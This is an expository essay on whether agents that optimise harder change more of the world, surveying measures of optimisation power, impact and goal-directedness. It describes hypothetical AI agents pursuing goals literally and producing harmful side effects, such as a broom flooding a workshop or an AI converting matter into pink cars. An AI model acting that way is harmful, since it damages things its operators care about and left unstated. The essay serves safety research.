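# Optimisation Strength and Far-Reaching Effects: Do Agents That Optimise Harder Change More of the World?

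## The question and the ideas it rests on

To optimise is to search among possible courses of action for one that leads to a good result by some standard. An agent that optimises harder gets results that rank higher by its own standard, whether because it searches longer, predicts better or has more resources. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, suspect that such an agent also tends to change more of the world, including parts that its goal does not cover. A mining company fits this pattern, since it moves more earth when it tries harder to extract ore, but a chess program that searches more deeply changes nothing beyond the board.

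Suppose someone instructs an agent to make sure a cauldron is full of water. The agent can simply fill it. It can also fill the cauldron and then flood the whole room, which makes the cauldron more likely to stay full, because a submerged cauldron loses no water to evaporation. Flooding ruins the room, but it is a slightly better plan according to the literal instruction.

The cauldron comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water for him and then cannot stop it. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies advanced AI, presents the scene as fairly realistic for fiction about AI.

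An agent can change the world by steering it, which makes particular outcomes more probable, or by disturbing it, which changes what happens without favouring any particular outcome. Suppose an agent floods a room because its plan requires the water to stand above the rim of a cauldron. The water level is a result of steering, while the chairs that drift about and come to rest anywhere have been disturbed. An agent might do a lot of one and little of the other, so anyone who claims that stronger agents "change more" needs to specify which kind of change they mean.

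### Agents, goals and a formal model

Most of the standard terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An agent is a system that receives information and chooses what to do. The environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with. An action is something the agent can choose to do at a given moment, such as pouring a bucket or waiting. A policy is a rule that takes the agent's information and gives an action, or a probability for each action. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a cycle in which the agent passes its internal state to its policy, acts, receives a new observation from the environment and updates its internal state before acting again.

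A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. MIRI gives the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Actions rarely guarantee their results, so an agent needs a way to compare gambles. The usual way is to compare their expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. For the broom, expected utility is just the probability that the cauldron is full.

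A maximiser is an agent that picks whichever option has the highest expected utility. No physical agent can examine every option, so the talk describes the broom's rule as "sorta-argmax", where "argmax" means the option that yields the maximum. The broom searches through actions for as long as its resources allow and picks one that scores relatively high. Two agents with the same utility function can therefore search to different depths and settle on different plans.

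The common formal model for all this is the Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- a set of states that the environment can be in
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every present state and action
- rewards, which attach a number to what happens at each step

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A minimal cauldron model needs three states: cauldron empty, cauldron full in a dry room, and cauldron full in a flooded room. If the reward is 1 whenever the cauldron is full, the two full-cauldron states have the same reward. Any preference between them must come from the transition probabilities, which determine how likely each is to lead to a full cauldron at the next step.

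How much the next step counts depends on the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The agent's return, the total it tries to make large, is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. With γ = 0 the agent attends only to the immediate reward, and an agent of that sort has no reason to flood a room today against evaporation next week. With γ close to 1 it may have one.

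Murphy also describes a version in which the agent never sees the true state, only observations that may be noisy or incomplete. The agent then works from a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A broom can therefore be very confident that the cauldron is full without being certain, and the argument that it would cause a flood depends largely on that remaining doubt.

### Entropy and KL divergence

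A policy usually leaves several outcomes possible. It produces a probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome a probability, and these add up to 1. To see what difference an agent makes, we compare the actual distribution with a reference distribution, which gives the probabilities if the agent were absent, acted at random or did nothing.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution $P$ over outcomes $x$,

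$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. *Introduction to abstract entropy*, an essay written as groundwork for a study of optimisation, explains the bit through the children's game *Guess Who?*, in which players identify a hidden card by asking yes-or-no questions. A good question eliminates half of the remaining cards, so eight equally likely cards take three questions, or three bits. If an opponent picks the card "Susan" half the time, the sensible opening question is whether the card is Susan, because the aim is to halve the remaining probability and not the number of cards. An outcome with probability 1/4 lies two halvings down and costs two bits. Entropy is the average cost.

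The essay briefly summarises the idea as "optimization is a decrease in entropy", but adds that this phrase hides "innumerable subtleties". A marble in a box shows what the summary gets right. The marble is equally likely to be in any of the box's 16 slots, so the entropy is 4 bits. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble settles in one of the 4 slots on the lower side, each equally likely, so the entropy falls to 2 bits. The tilt has halved the possibilities twice, from 16 to 8 to 4, and so has performed 2 bits of optimisation.

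KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) generalises this calculation. It measures how far an actual distribution $P$ departs from a reference distribution $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In the marble example, the tilt raises the probability of each of the four lower slots from 1/16 to 1/4, a ratio of 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2. The four terms of 1/4 × 2 add up to 2 bits. A less reliable tilt that lands the marble on the lower side only 90 per cent of the time gives about 1.4 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the agent brings about any outcome that has zero probability under the reference distribution, so the choice of reference matters a good deal.

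When every outcome is equally likely under the reference distribution, KL divergence equals the fall in entropy. Otherwise, KL divergence can be positive even when entropy rises. Suppose that without interference the marble has an 85 per cent chance of lying in slot 3 and a 1 per cent chance of lying in each of the other fifteen. Someone then shakes the box while holding it level, which makes all sixteen slots equally likely. Entropy rises from about 1.2 bits to 4. The KL divergence is about 2.2 bits, more than the 2 bits from the careful tilt, although the shake favours no slot over any other. KL divergence therefore measures disturbance as well as steering. It also does not depend on the agent's preferences, so a tilt towards the agent's four least favourite slots scores the same 2 bits as a tilt towards its four favourites. A measure of optimisation strength must also include the agent's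 ranking of outcomes.

### Capability, strength, goal scope and permission

When people call an agent "powerful", they may mean that it can do a great deal, that it is currently trying very hard, that its goal is broad, or that its operators let it act freely. These properties can vary separately, and arguments about far-reaching effects go wrong when they switch from one meaning to another.

Capability is what an agent could achieve if it applied itself fully. Optimisation strength is how far it actually pushes outcomes up its ranking on a given occasion. Capability sets a ceiling on strength, and an agent can operate well below that ceiling. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the shortfall in language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. They scored each model on

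$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of capabilities} - \text{random score}}$$

so that 1 means full use of whatever ability the model has and 0 means no better than chance. A clumsy agent that does its best can still score 1.

The "full use" term is difficult because nobody can observe it directly, so the researchers estimated it from subtasks. In one test, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measuring tool had random error. The researchers first had each model estimate one block's height as a separate task and recorded its errors. Then they simulated which blocks a builder with errors of that size would choose, and compared the simulated towers with the ones the model built.

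They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at assembling a specified tower when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not up to the estimated ceiling, and a discouraging instruction lowered them.

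These are old models in a toy world of at most five blocks, so the scores matter little now. The more general finding is that optimisation strength is separate from ability, since the same system, with the same abilities, optimised harder in some settings than in others. Inferring optimisation strength from behaviour is difficult, however. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training for brevity or speed may have given their models aims that compete with careful stacking.

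Goal scope is how much of the world, and how long a stretch of time, a goal concerns. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), defines a "task" as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region, a limited time and a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because it concerns every paperclip anywhere, at any future time. A maximiser that can never be quite certain of success always has some use for more effort, even when its goal looks like a task, such as filling one cauldron by one o'clock. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives a more extreme example: if the goal is that at least one car be pink, turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes success slightly more probable. Narrow scope therefore does not limit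 how strongly an agent optimises. An agent can also pursue a wide goal weakly, like a person who wishes for world peace but only signs one petition.

Permission is what the agent's operators authorise it to do. Human organisations routinely separate it from ability. For example, an employee may be able to approve a payment but still need a manager's signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same idea to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They grade each system on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company lets it do. The permission scale runs from "hands on", where a person calls the agent for each small job, to "mind off", where people set policies in advance and the agent acts alone within them. The capability grade limits how much permission makes sense, but the decision depends on risk and on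 whether people can reverse the agent's actions. A coding agent's changes to a shared repository, for example, are much easier to undo than commands to a chemical plant.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as a design decision. They hold an agent's model, tools and environment fixed and describe five ways of dividing the same job between agent and user. Others use the term more loosely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the field has no standard way of grading autonomy. The lower levels of their own scale depend on whether a system "can conduct" one automated task or a range of them, where "can" could mean either that the system is able to or that it is permitted to.

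Permission also covers actions and not their consequences. An agent with authority over a single tap can flood a house.

Designers could intervene on any of the four, but some are easier to adjust than others. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, notes that an AI with a limited job may need only limited powers, but that limiting ability selectively is hard. A general system doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so engineers can't simply leave one weaker than the other. Satisficers and quantilisers, which settle for less than the best option, limit optimisation strength instead. Impact penalties address the resulting changes to the world.

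### Why the link between strength and reach matters

People who write down goals leave things out. MIRI compares the broom's utility function with the one that Mickey would endorse on reflection. Both assign 1 to a full cauldron, but Mickey's also subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and a million if someone dies, and it includes many other terms that he would never think to list. Leaving these out does almost no harm while the broom is weak, because a broom that can manage only a few buckets will fill the cauldron under either function. The omissions matter only when the broom is strong enough to find and carry out plans that the two functions rank differently, such as flooding the workshop.

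The talk quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who states the worry in general terms. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. In the workshop, the depth of water on the floor is such a variable. This happens often rather than always, because the system has no reason to change a variable that has no bearing on its objective. The danger comes from variables that the objective omits but that still help to achieve it, even slightly, as a flooded floor helps to keep a cauldron full.

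If strength and reach do rise together, a small mistake in an agent's goal does more harm as the agent becomes more powerful, and developers would have reason to accept a weaker optimiser, or one penalised for side effects, even if it is somewhat less useful. If they do not, giving up that usefulness may bring little benefit. A stronger agent might even cause fewer side effects, since a better search can also find a way to fill the cauldron without spilling any water.

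## What it means to optimise harder

Testing whether stronger optimisers change more of the world requires a way to tell which of two optimisers is stronger. Researchers have proposed several measures but have not agreed on one. Some are based on how unlikely the result would have been without the agent. Others are based on whether the process recovers after being pushed off course. The two approaches can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

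### How small a target the agent hit

The usual starting point is Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a reference distribution $Q$. The optimisation power of an outcome $x$ is

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} Q(y)$$

where the sum runs over every outcome $y$ that ranks at least as high as $x$. This is the probability of doing at least as well without the agent, converted into bits.

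Suppose an agent faces 1,024 equally likely plans and picks the best. Only one plan in 1,024 is that good, so the agent scores 10 bits. The second-best plan would score 9 bits, because two plans are at least that good, and the 512th would score 1 bit. If a plan's outcome is uncertain, its score is the average over its possible outcomes.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to match a Shakespeare play.

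The score depends heavily on the reference distribution. Suppose a robot tidies a room that had only 1 chance in 2,048 of becoming tidy without it. The robot scores 11 bits. If there was a 50% chance that a flatmate would have tidied the room anyway, the robot scores 1 bit for the same work. Yudkowsky thinks people often change the reference distribution without noticing. They compare a machine's solution with what any competent person would find obvious, rather than with random noise, and he gives this as one reason people said AI had made no progress.

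The measure also requires the observer to know what the agent wants. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so an observer could imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. To rule this out, Yudkowsky requires that describing what the mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the total description of events. A preference for one random sequence does not meet this requirement, because it takes as long to write down as the sequence itself.

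*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a later measure, "maximum entropy goal-directedness", that works even when the agent's goal is unknown. It adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that would explain an agent's behaviour. Investigators can apply the measure with one known utility function or with a class of candidates.

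In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a raw number of bits. Another reader pointed out that the formula ignores the number of trials, which is a limitation if "optimising harder" means making more effort. For example, someone who presses a button that brings about the best of a trillion equally likely worlds scores about 40 bits without searching at all.

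A third reader questioned using bits as evidence that an optimiser is present. Suppose every optimiser that might be at work would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result then suggests that no optimiser is at work, even though chance alone would do that well only one time in 1,024.

### Counting how much better the outcome is

A ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power*, a post that criticises Yudkowsky's measure, describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Its author does not think such an AI should be feared.

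A measure that ignores the size of gains can even rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose there are three outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, each equally likely by default. One agent always gets 3. Another tosses a coin and gets either 0 or 4, so its expected utility is only 2. Yet the first agent scores 0.58 bits and the second averages 0.79, because the top outcome scores 1.58 bits and the bottom one cannot score below zero. An agent that does nothing, leaving all three outcomes equally likely, still averages 0.72 bits.

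The obvious repair of putting the utilities into the formula is difficult because utility has no natural unit or zero point, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by 10, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change the agent's choices, so a good measure should give the same score before and after. Yudkowsky's does, because these changes don't affect the ranking.

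One variant measures every utility from that of the worst possible outcome, $u_{\min}$:

$$OP_{\min}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} Q(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}{\sum_{y} Q(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}$$

It measures the share of the default expected utility, above the minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as this one. A simpler variant divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the agent's starting expected utility.

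John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, connects utility to the length of a message. Imagine a code for reporting what happened, with short codewords for outcomes that the agent likes and long ones for outcomes it dislikes. We can build such a code by turning utilities into probabilities,

$$q_u(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}$$

and giving each outcome a codeword of $-\log_2 q_u(x)$ bits. In the example, the outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 get codewords of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. An agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected length of the report. The number of bits it saves, compared with the default, could serve as a measure of optimisation.

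The table shows each score when the agent makes the best of the three outcomes certain. In the last column, we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening with or without the agent.

| Measure | Original utilities | Utilities × 10 | 100 added to each | Invented outcome added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only (bits) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Measured from the worst outcome (bits) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
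| Gain relative to starting level | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Description length saved (bits) | 1.67 | 16.7 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The invented outcome, with a utility of −1,000, nearly doubles the score that measures utility from the worst outcome, although the agent's situation hasn't changed. The real utilities become 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, which are almost equal, so the formula goes back to counting outcomes, as Yudkowsky's does. Wentworth's version has a different weakness. Each bit saved equals one unit of expected utility, so writing the same utilities in units one-tenth the size makes the score ten times larger.

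There is a mathematical reason why these repairs keep failing. We might reasonably ask a measure to meet six conditions:

- small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly
- multiplying every utility by a positive number makes no difference
- adding a constant to every utility makes no difference
- the score is zero if expected utility has not changed
- a higher expected utility always gives a higher score
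- the score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its outcomes

The last condition means that the score is the expected value of some number attached to each outcome. These numbers must rank gambles in the same order as the original utilities do. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they must then be the original utilities, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. Any measure that meets all six conditions is therefore expected utility on a different scale, and anyone who wants a more informative measure has to drop at least one condition.

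Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested a measure that gives up the averaging condition. It asks for the smallest disturbance that would have done the agent at least as much good. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, $P$ as the actual distribution and $P'$ as any alternative to it, a version of the idea is

$$OP_{\text{least}} = \min_{P':\;E_{P'}[u]\,\ge\,E_P[u]} D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q)$$

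Suppose an agent wants the marble to land in the lower eight of the box's 16 slots but does not care which one. The tilt that always lands it in the bottom four has a KL divergence of 2 bits, as before. A tilt that made the lower eight slots equally likely would have satisfied the agent just as well, with a divergence of 1 bit. The agent therefore gets credit for 1 bit of steering, and the other bit is disturbance that its goal did not require.

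Garrabrant's own formula takes the divergence in the opposite order, with the default distribution first. That version fails when success is certain, giving the marble's tilter an infinite score because guaranteed success rules out slots that the default allows.

### Picking the best of many samples

One common way to make an AI system optimise harder is to generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest on some test. This is best-of-n sampling, where $n$ is the number of answers. It supplies what Yudkowsky's formula lacks, a direct link between the number of trials and the number of bits. The KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones is

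$$D_{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The formula can be derived by describing each answer by the fraction $v$ of ordinary answers that it beats. For a single random answer, $v$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, the probability density at $v$ is $n v^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ answers could be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all fall below it. This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of such an answer. Its logarithm is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln v$, and the average of $\ln v$ over the winners is $-1/n$, which gives the formula. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. If ties are possible, the true divergence is somewhat lower.

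With $n$ = 1,024, the formula gives 6.93 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, which is 8.6 bits. After the first few samples, each doubling of $n$ adds about one bit.

This figure is lower than the 10 bits given earlier for picking the best of 1,024 plans because the earlier agent had the complete list and was certain to find the best plan on it. An agent that draws 1,024 samples from a much larger pool finds an answer in the top 1/1,024 of that pool only about 63 per cent of the time.

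Selection makes the very best answers 1,024 times more likely, an increase of 10 bits. An answer at the edge of the top 1/1,024 becomes only about 377 times more likely, an increase of 8.6 bits, and answers further down gain less. The KL divergence averages over all the answers that might be selected, so it is always below 10 bits. A quantiliser that chose evenly from the top 1/1,024 would give exactly 10 bits.

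Yudkowsky's formula gives yet another figure for the same procedure, an average of 10.8 bits for the best of 1,024 samples. The average is above 10 bits because a lucky draw sometimes lands far above the top 1/1,024 threshold, and its score has no upper limit. Even a single random draw, which involves no selection and has a KL divergence of zero, averages 1.44 bits. People who quote "bits of optimisation" therefore need to name the formula they used.

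The best-of-n formula contains only the number of samples, so the score doesn't depend on what the selection is for. Choosing the most convincing of 1,024 essays scores 8.6 bits, and so does choosing the one that comes first in alphabetical order. If all the essays are about equally convincing, choosing the most convincing one scores the same but improves the result by almost nothing. The formula also leaves out any optimisation before sampling. A well-trained model may give an excellent answer at the first attempt, but with $n$ = 1 its score is zero.

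### Systems that return to their course

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimisation by how a system behaves rather than by improbability. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It begins with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, its next steps correct the change and it still arrives at 1.414. Similarly, a building crew will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls don't correct for changes in this way, since moving one while they are bouncing around changes where they all come to rest. A satellite that gets a push stays in its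 new orbit.

On this account, a stronger optimiser can absorb more kinds of disturbance, or larger ones. Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If someone moves the ball up the slope, gravity is enough to bring it back down. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, only the robot can get the ball past it, so the system with the robot is the stronger optimiser. With no barrier, Yudkowsky's formula gives the robot 0 bits, because the ball would have reached the bottom without the robot.

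The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the top. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it equally robust. The robot is retargetable, but a ball in a valley is not. A tree is harder to retarget than the robot because someone would have to alter the genes in all of its cells at once to change the shape of its leaves.

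Robustness also deals with an awkward case from the researcher Daniel Filan, in which a bottle cap keeps water inside a bottle. Against a reference distribution in which each molecule is equally likely to be inside or outside, the cap on a half-litre bottle would score more than 10²⁵ bits, one for each molecule. Flint does not count the capped bottle as an optimising system, because a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target.

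Some cases are still problems for his definition. A large black hole at the centre of a galaxy draws in matter from many starting positions, and small pushes don't stop it from growing, so the galaxy might count as a system that optimises for a large black hole. An agent that wants to travel as fast as possible has no fixed target configurations, since at any speed it would rather go faster. The definition also doesn't provide a single number for how hard a system optimises. If one system recovers from small pushes in many directions and another from large pushes in only a few, the definition doesn't determine which optimises harder.

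A related measure does give a number. It applies to a causal network, in which each node is a quantity that depends on other quantities. The investigator chooses an earlier node, a later node and a set of nodes $A$ that may be doing some optimising. They then make a small change to the earlier node and see how much the later one changes, first with $A$ free to respond and then with $A$ held at its original values:

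$$\text{Comp} = \frac{\text{change in the later node with } A \text{ free}}{\text{change in the later node with } A \text{ fixed}}, \qquad \text{Op} = -\ln|\text{Comp}|$$

Suppose someone briefly opens a window in a room with a thermostat, and the temperature drops by 1 degree. If the heater's output is held fixed, the room might still be 1 degree colder an hour later than if the window had stayed shut. If the thermostat can respond, the difference might be only 0.1 degrees. Comp is then 0.1 and Op is 2.3 nats. An Op of zero means that the thermostat's response makes no difference, and a negative Op means that it magnifies the change. Calculating Op doesn't require listing or ranking the possible outcomes.

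The measure can fail for the same thermostat if its power is limited, as it is in real heaters. Suppose the thermostat adjusts its output when the room is within 1 degree of a target of 25, and otherwise heats or cools at full power. In a very cold room, a slightly colder start doesn't change what the heater does, so the difference persists and Op is zero, even though the heater is running at full power.

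One fix is to add up 1 − Comp over a range of starting temperatures. In a simulation with starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees, where full power shifts the room by 1 degree per unit of time, the total after 10 units was about 20. It fell to about 10 when the heater had half the power. The 20 is the width in degrees of the range of starting temperatures from which the thermostat can bring the room to its target in that time, up to 10 degrees on either side. This fix assumes that a degree at the start is comparable with a degree at the end, which is natural for temperature but not for every quantity.

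The measure can also disagree with Flint's account. The Lorenz equations describe three linked variables that behave chaotically under some settings and all settle to zero under others. When they settle to zero, the system moves reliably towards a target, as Flint requires. But if we treat one variable as the possible optimiser, its score is negative, because its response temporarily enlarges the differences in the other two instead of correcting them. Under chaotic settings, the score swings wildly from one moment to the next.

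### What the scores leave out

These measures score how well a system hits a target or holds to it. By themselves, they contain no record of what else changed.

Suppose the cauldron had a 1 in 1,024 chance of being full without a broom. One broom fills it carefully and another floods the workshop. Yudkowsky's formula gives each broom 10 bits because both leave the cauldron full. The thermostat's score also stays the same whether its heater runs cleanly or fills the house with smoke. KL divergence can reflect a flood only if the description of outcomes includes the floor. The best-of-n formula compares only the answers, not what people do with them.

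Someone could close this gap by including the wider changes in the definition. *How to measure optimisation power* suggests reversing formulas designed to keep an AI's impact small, so that large departures from the status quo earn high scores. But "stronger optimisers change more of the world" would then be true by definition. Testing the claim requires separate measures of strength and reach.

Physics guarantees that optimisation disturbs the world somewhat, but the disturbance can be tiny. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed, and an agent that does not know which way it is set. Forcing the switch into the right position takes one bit of optimisation, the same as if the switch controlled a porch light. The second law of thermodynamics requires the agent to release a bit of entropy somewhere, but a single photon of waste heat radiated into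 empty space is enough.

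## What counts as a far-reaching effect

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2023) defines the effects of a mind as the differences between the world with that mind and the world as it would have been without it. If a builder puts up a house, the house is one of her effects, and so are the ruts her van leaves in the verge. An effect counts whether or not she wanted it or knows about it.

The world without the mind is imaginary, so someone has to specify how the mind's influence was removed. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on measuring an AI's impact, suggests a chance event with a small probability of undoing the effect. We can then compare against the case in which the effect was undone, without having to change the earlier history.

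### Size, direction and permanence

Benson-Tilsen separates the size of a mind's effects, which depends on how strong the mind is, from their direction, which is the sort of changes it makes. Two property developers with equal skill and money may change a city by about the same amount, even if one builds hospitals and the other builds casinos. He warns that "direction" is only a metaphor, because a mind's effects may have no compact summary.

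The size of a thing's effects is not enough to identify it as a mind. The universe as a whole has larger effects than anything in it, so he narrows the question to things with especially large effects for their size. A powerful bomb meets that condition, and a hypothetical bomb that destroys the vacuum of space would meet even a stricter one. His list of candidates includes nations, advanced AIs, superviruses and such bombs, which he concedes is not a natural category. He settles on things that have large effects "by the same route that humanity reshapes the Earth".

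Benson-Tilsen also separates reversible effects from final ones. A mind often changes things only as a step towards something else, as the builder does when she puts up scaffolding and later takes it down. He wants to know what determines the effects that remain at the end.

A commenter objected that nothing is reversible in a "block universe", which *Timeless Control* describes as the universe considered from outside time, as one four-dimensional block. Scaffolding that stands on Tuesday is a permanent part of the block, even if the builder removes it on Friday. The commenter added that a mind's effects may all disappear in the end as entropy rises, and suggested asking about their approximate direction across space and time instead. Benson-Tilsen replied that "reversible" refers to any sequence in which earlier things determine later ones, whether or not they physically cause them. He agreed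 that the word needs more explanation, but thought the intuition behind it should be trusted until someone proves otherwise.

The appeal to a block universe is the weaker part of the objection. A block universe still has a Tuesday and a Friday, and we can compare each with the same day in the world without the builder. "Reversed" only needs to mean that the two worlds differ on Tuesday and match on Friday. The point about entropy is harder to answer. If every possible history ends in the same thin gas, no mind has any final effects, so "final" has to mean "at some chosen date". The match on Friday is also only approximate, because the air that flowed around the scaffolding will never return to where it would have been, even though the scaffolding is gone.

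### Four notions of reach

"Far-reaching" needs the same care, because it can refer to at least four things:

- how many variables differ from what they would have been
- how far the probabilities of outcomes shift
- how far that shift extends in space and time
- how much other agents' options change

Counting changed variables is the simplest measure, but chaos makes it almost useless over long periods. Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation* examines the familiar example of a butterfly that flaps its wings in Brazil a month before a tornado in Texas. In a chaotic system, small differences tend to grow exponentially, so an otherwise identical world without the flap soon has different weather. Nearly every event is therefore sensitive to nearly everything that happened long enough before it. But the differences need time to grow, so a sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down makes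 no difference to whether it does.

A broom that fills a cauldron carefully therefore scores about the same after a few months as one that floods the workshop, since each has changed the course of nearly all the world's air. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that if influencing any butterfly moves every atom in the atmosphere anyway, an AI that tries to keep such a count low can put the atoms where it wants them without raising the count.

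The probabilities behave differently. For a tornado at a sufficiently late time $t$,

$$P(\text{tornado}_t \mid \text{flap}, k) \approx P(\text{tornado}_t \mid \text{no flap}, k) \approx P(\text{tornado}_t)$$

where $k$ is the exact state of everything except the butterfly. To see why, note that "flap" covers a whole range of slightly different wing movements. Each exact movement leads either to a tornado or to no tornado. Park compares the movements that lead to a tornado with tiny sprinkles in a cookie. They lie all through the "flap" range, and equally thickly through the "no flap" range. Someone who learns only that the butterfly flapped has no reason to change their estimate of the tornado's probability. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who introduced the example, made a similar point when he said that a flap which can help to produce a tornado can equally well help to prevent one.

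Suppose the chance of a tornado at a particular place and hour is 1 in 100,000 whether or not a butterfly flaps its wings, so the flap doesn't change the probability. Even so, if the butterfly flapped and the tornado came, the tornado would almost certainly not have happened without the flap. The weather would have developed differently, and a 1-in-100,000 outcome is unlikely to occur again. Sunshine over the Mojave Desert would probably have occurred anyway, because it is likely however the weather develops.

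Park's argument idealises the weather by assuming deterministic physics, and the probabilities become exactly equal only after infinite time. In real weather models, how much small errors grow also varies a good deal. *Does butterfly affect?* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that everything else stays fixed. It argues that in a chaotic system with a little random noise at every moment, a single flap typically has no effect that stands out above the noise.

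How far an effect spreads and how long it lasts depend on which difference we track. The butterfly's changes to individual air movements eventually go round the world, while its effect on the probabilities fades. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades an agent's causal impact from "minor", which is typically local and temporary, through lasting changes to several parts of a system, to "comprehensive", where the agent comes close to controlling its whole environment. This scale combines spread with duration, although a widespread effect can be brief, such as a power cut that affects a whole country for an hour, and a local one can last for decades, such as an initial carved in a tree.

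An action can also affect other agents' options. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes as turntrout, divides impact into what matters only to agents with particular goals and what matters to agents in general. When someone is promoted, the new position may matter only to people who care about that job, but the extra money is useful for many goals. His example of an impact on agents in general is a meteor hitting the Earth, though even that depends on where an agent is. His Pebblehoarders, imaginary beings who value pebbles, would not mind a disaster that didn't put them in danger.

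Turner goes further and argues that impact consists entirely of changes in what agents can attain, so differences in the physical state of the world add nothing to the explanation. This fits how people talk about impact, since they don't usually object to a rearranged atmosphere if the weather is no worse. It is less suitable as a complete account of physical effects, because a flood changes a planet even if no agent will ever live there.

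### Disturbance and steering

The butterfly disturbs the weather but doesn't steer it. To steer the weather with a flap, an agent would have to know the exact state of the atmosphere and work out what weather each of many almost identical wing movements would cause. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence that starts with even slight uncertainty. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't let an agent steer everything it can disturb. To control a chaotic system, an intelligent agent usually has to watch what happens and keep making corrections.

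The same event can count as steering at one level of description and as disturbance at another. A bomb makes it almost certain that a building will collapse, which is steering if we describe the building only as "standing" or "collapsed". But the bomb also throws bricks to places nobody could have predicted, so much of the change is disturbance if we describe the position of every brick.

As the level shake of the marble's box showed, we can't tell the two apart from a shift in probabilities alone. We also need to know which outcomes became more probable. The agent had some control over the direction if it could have chosen differently and predictably made another outcome more probable.

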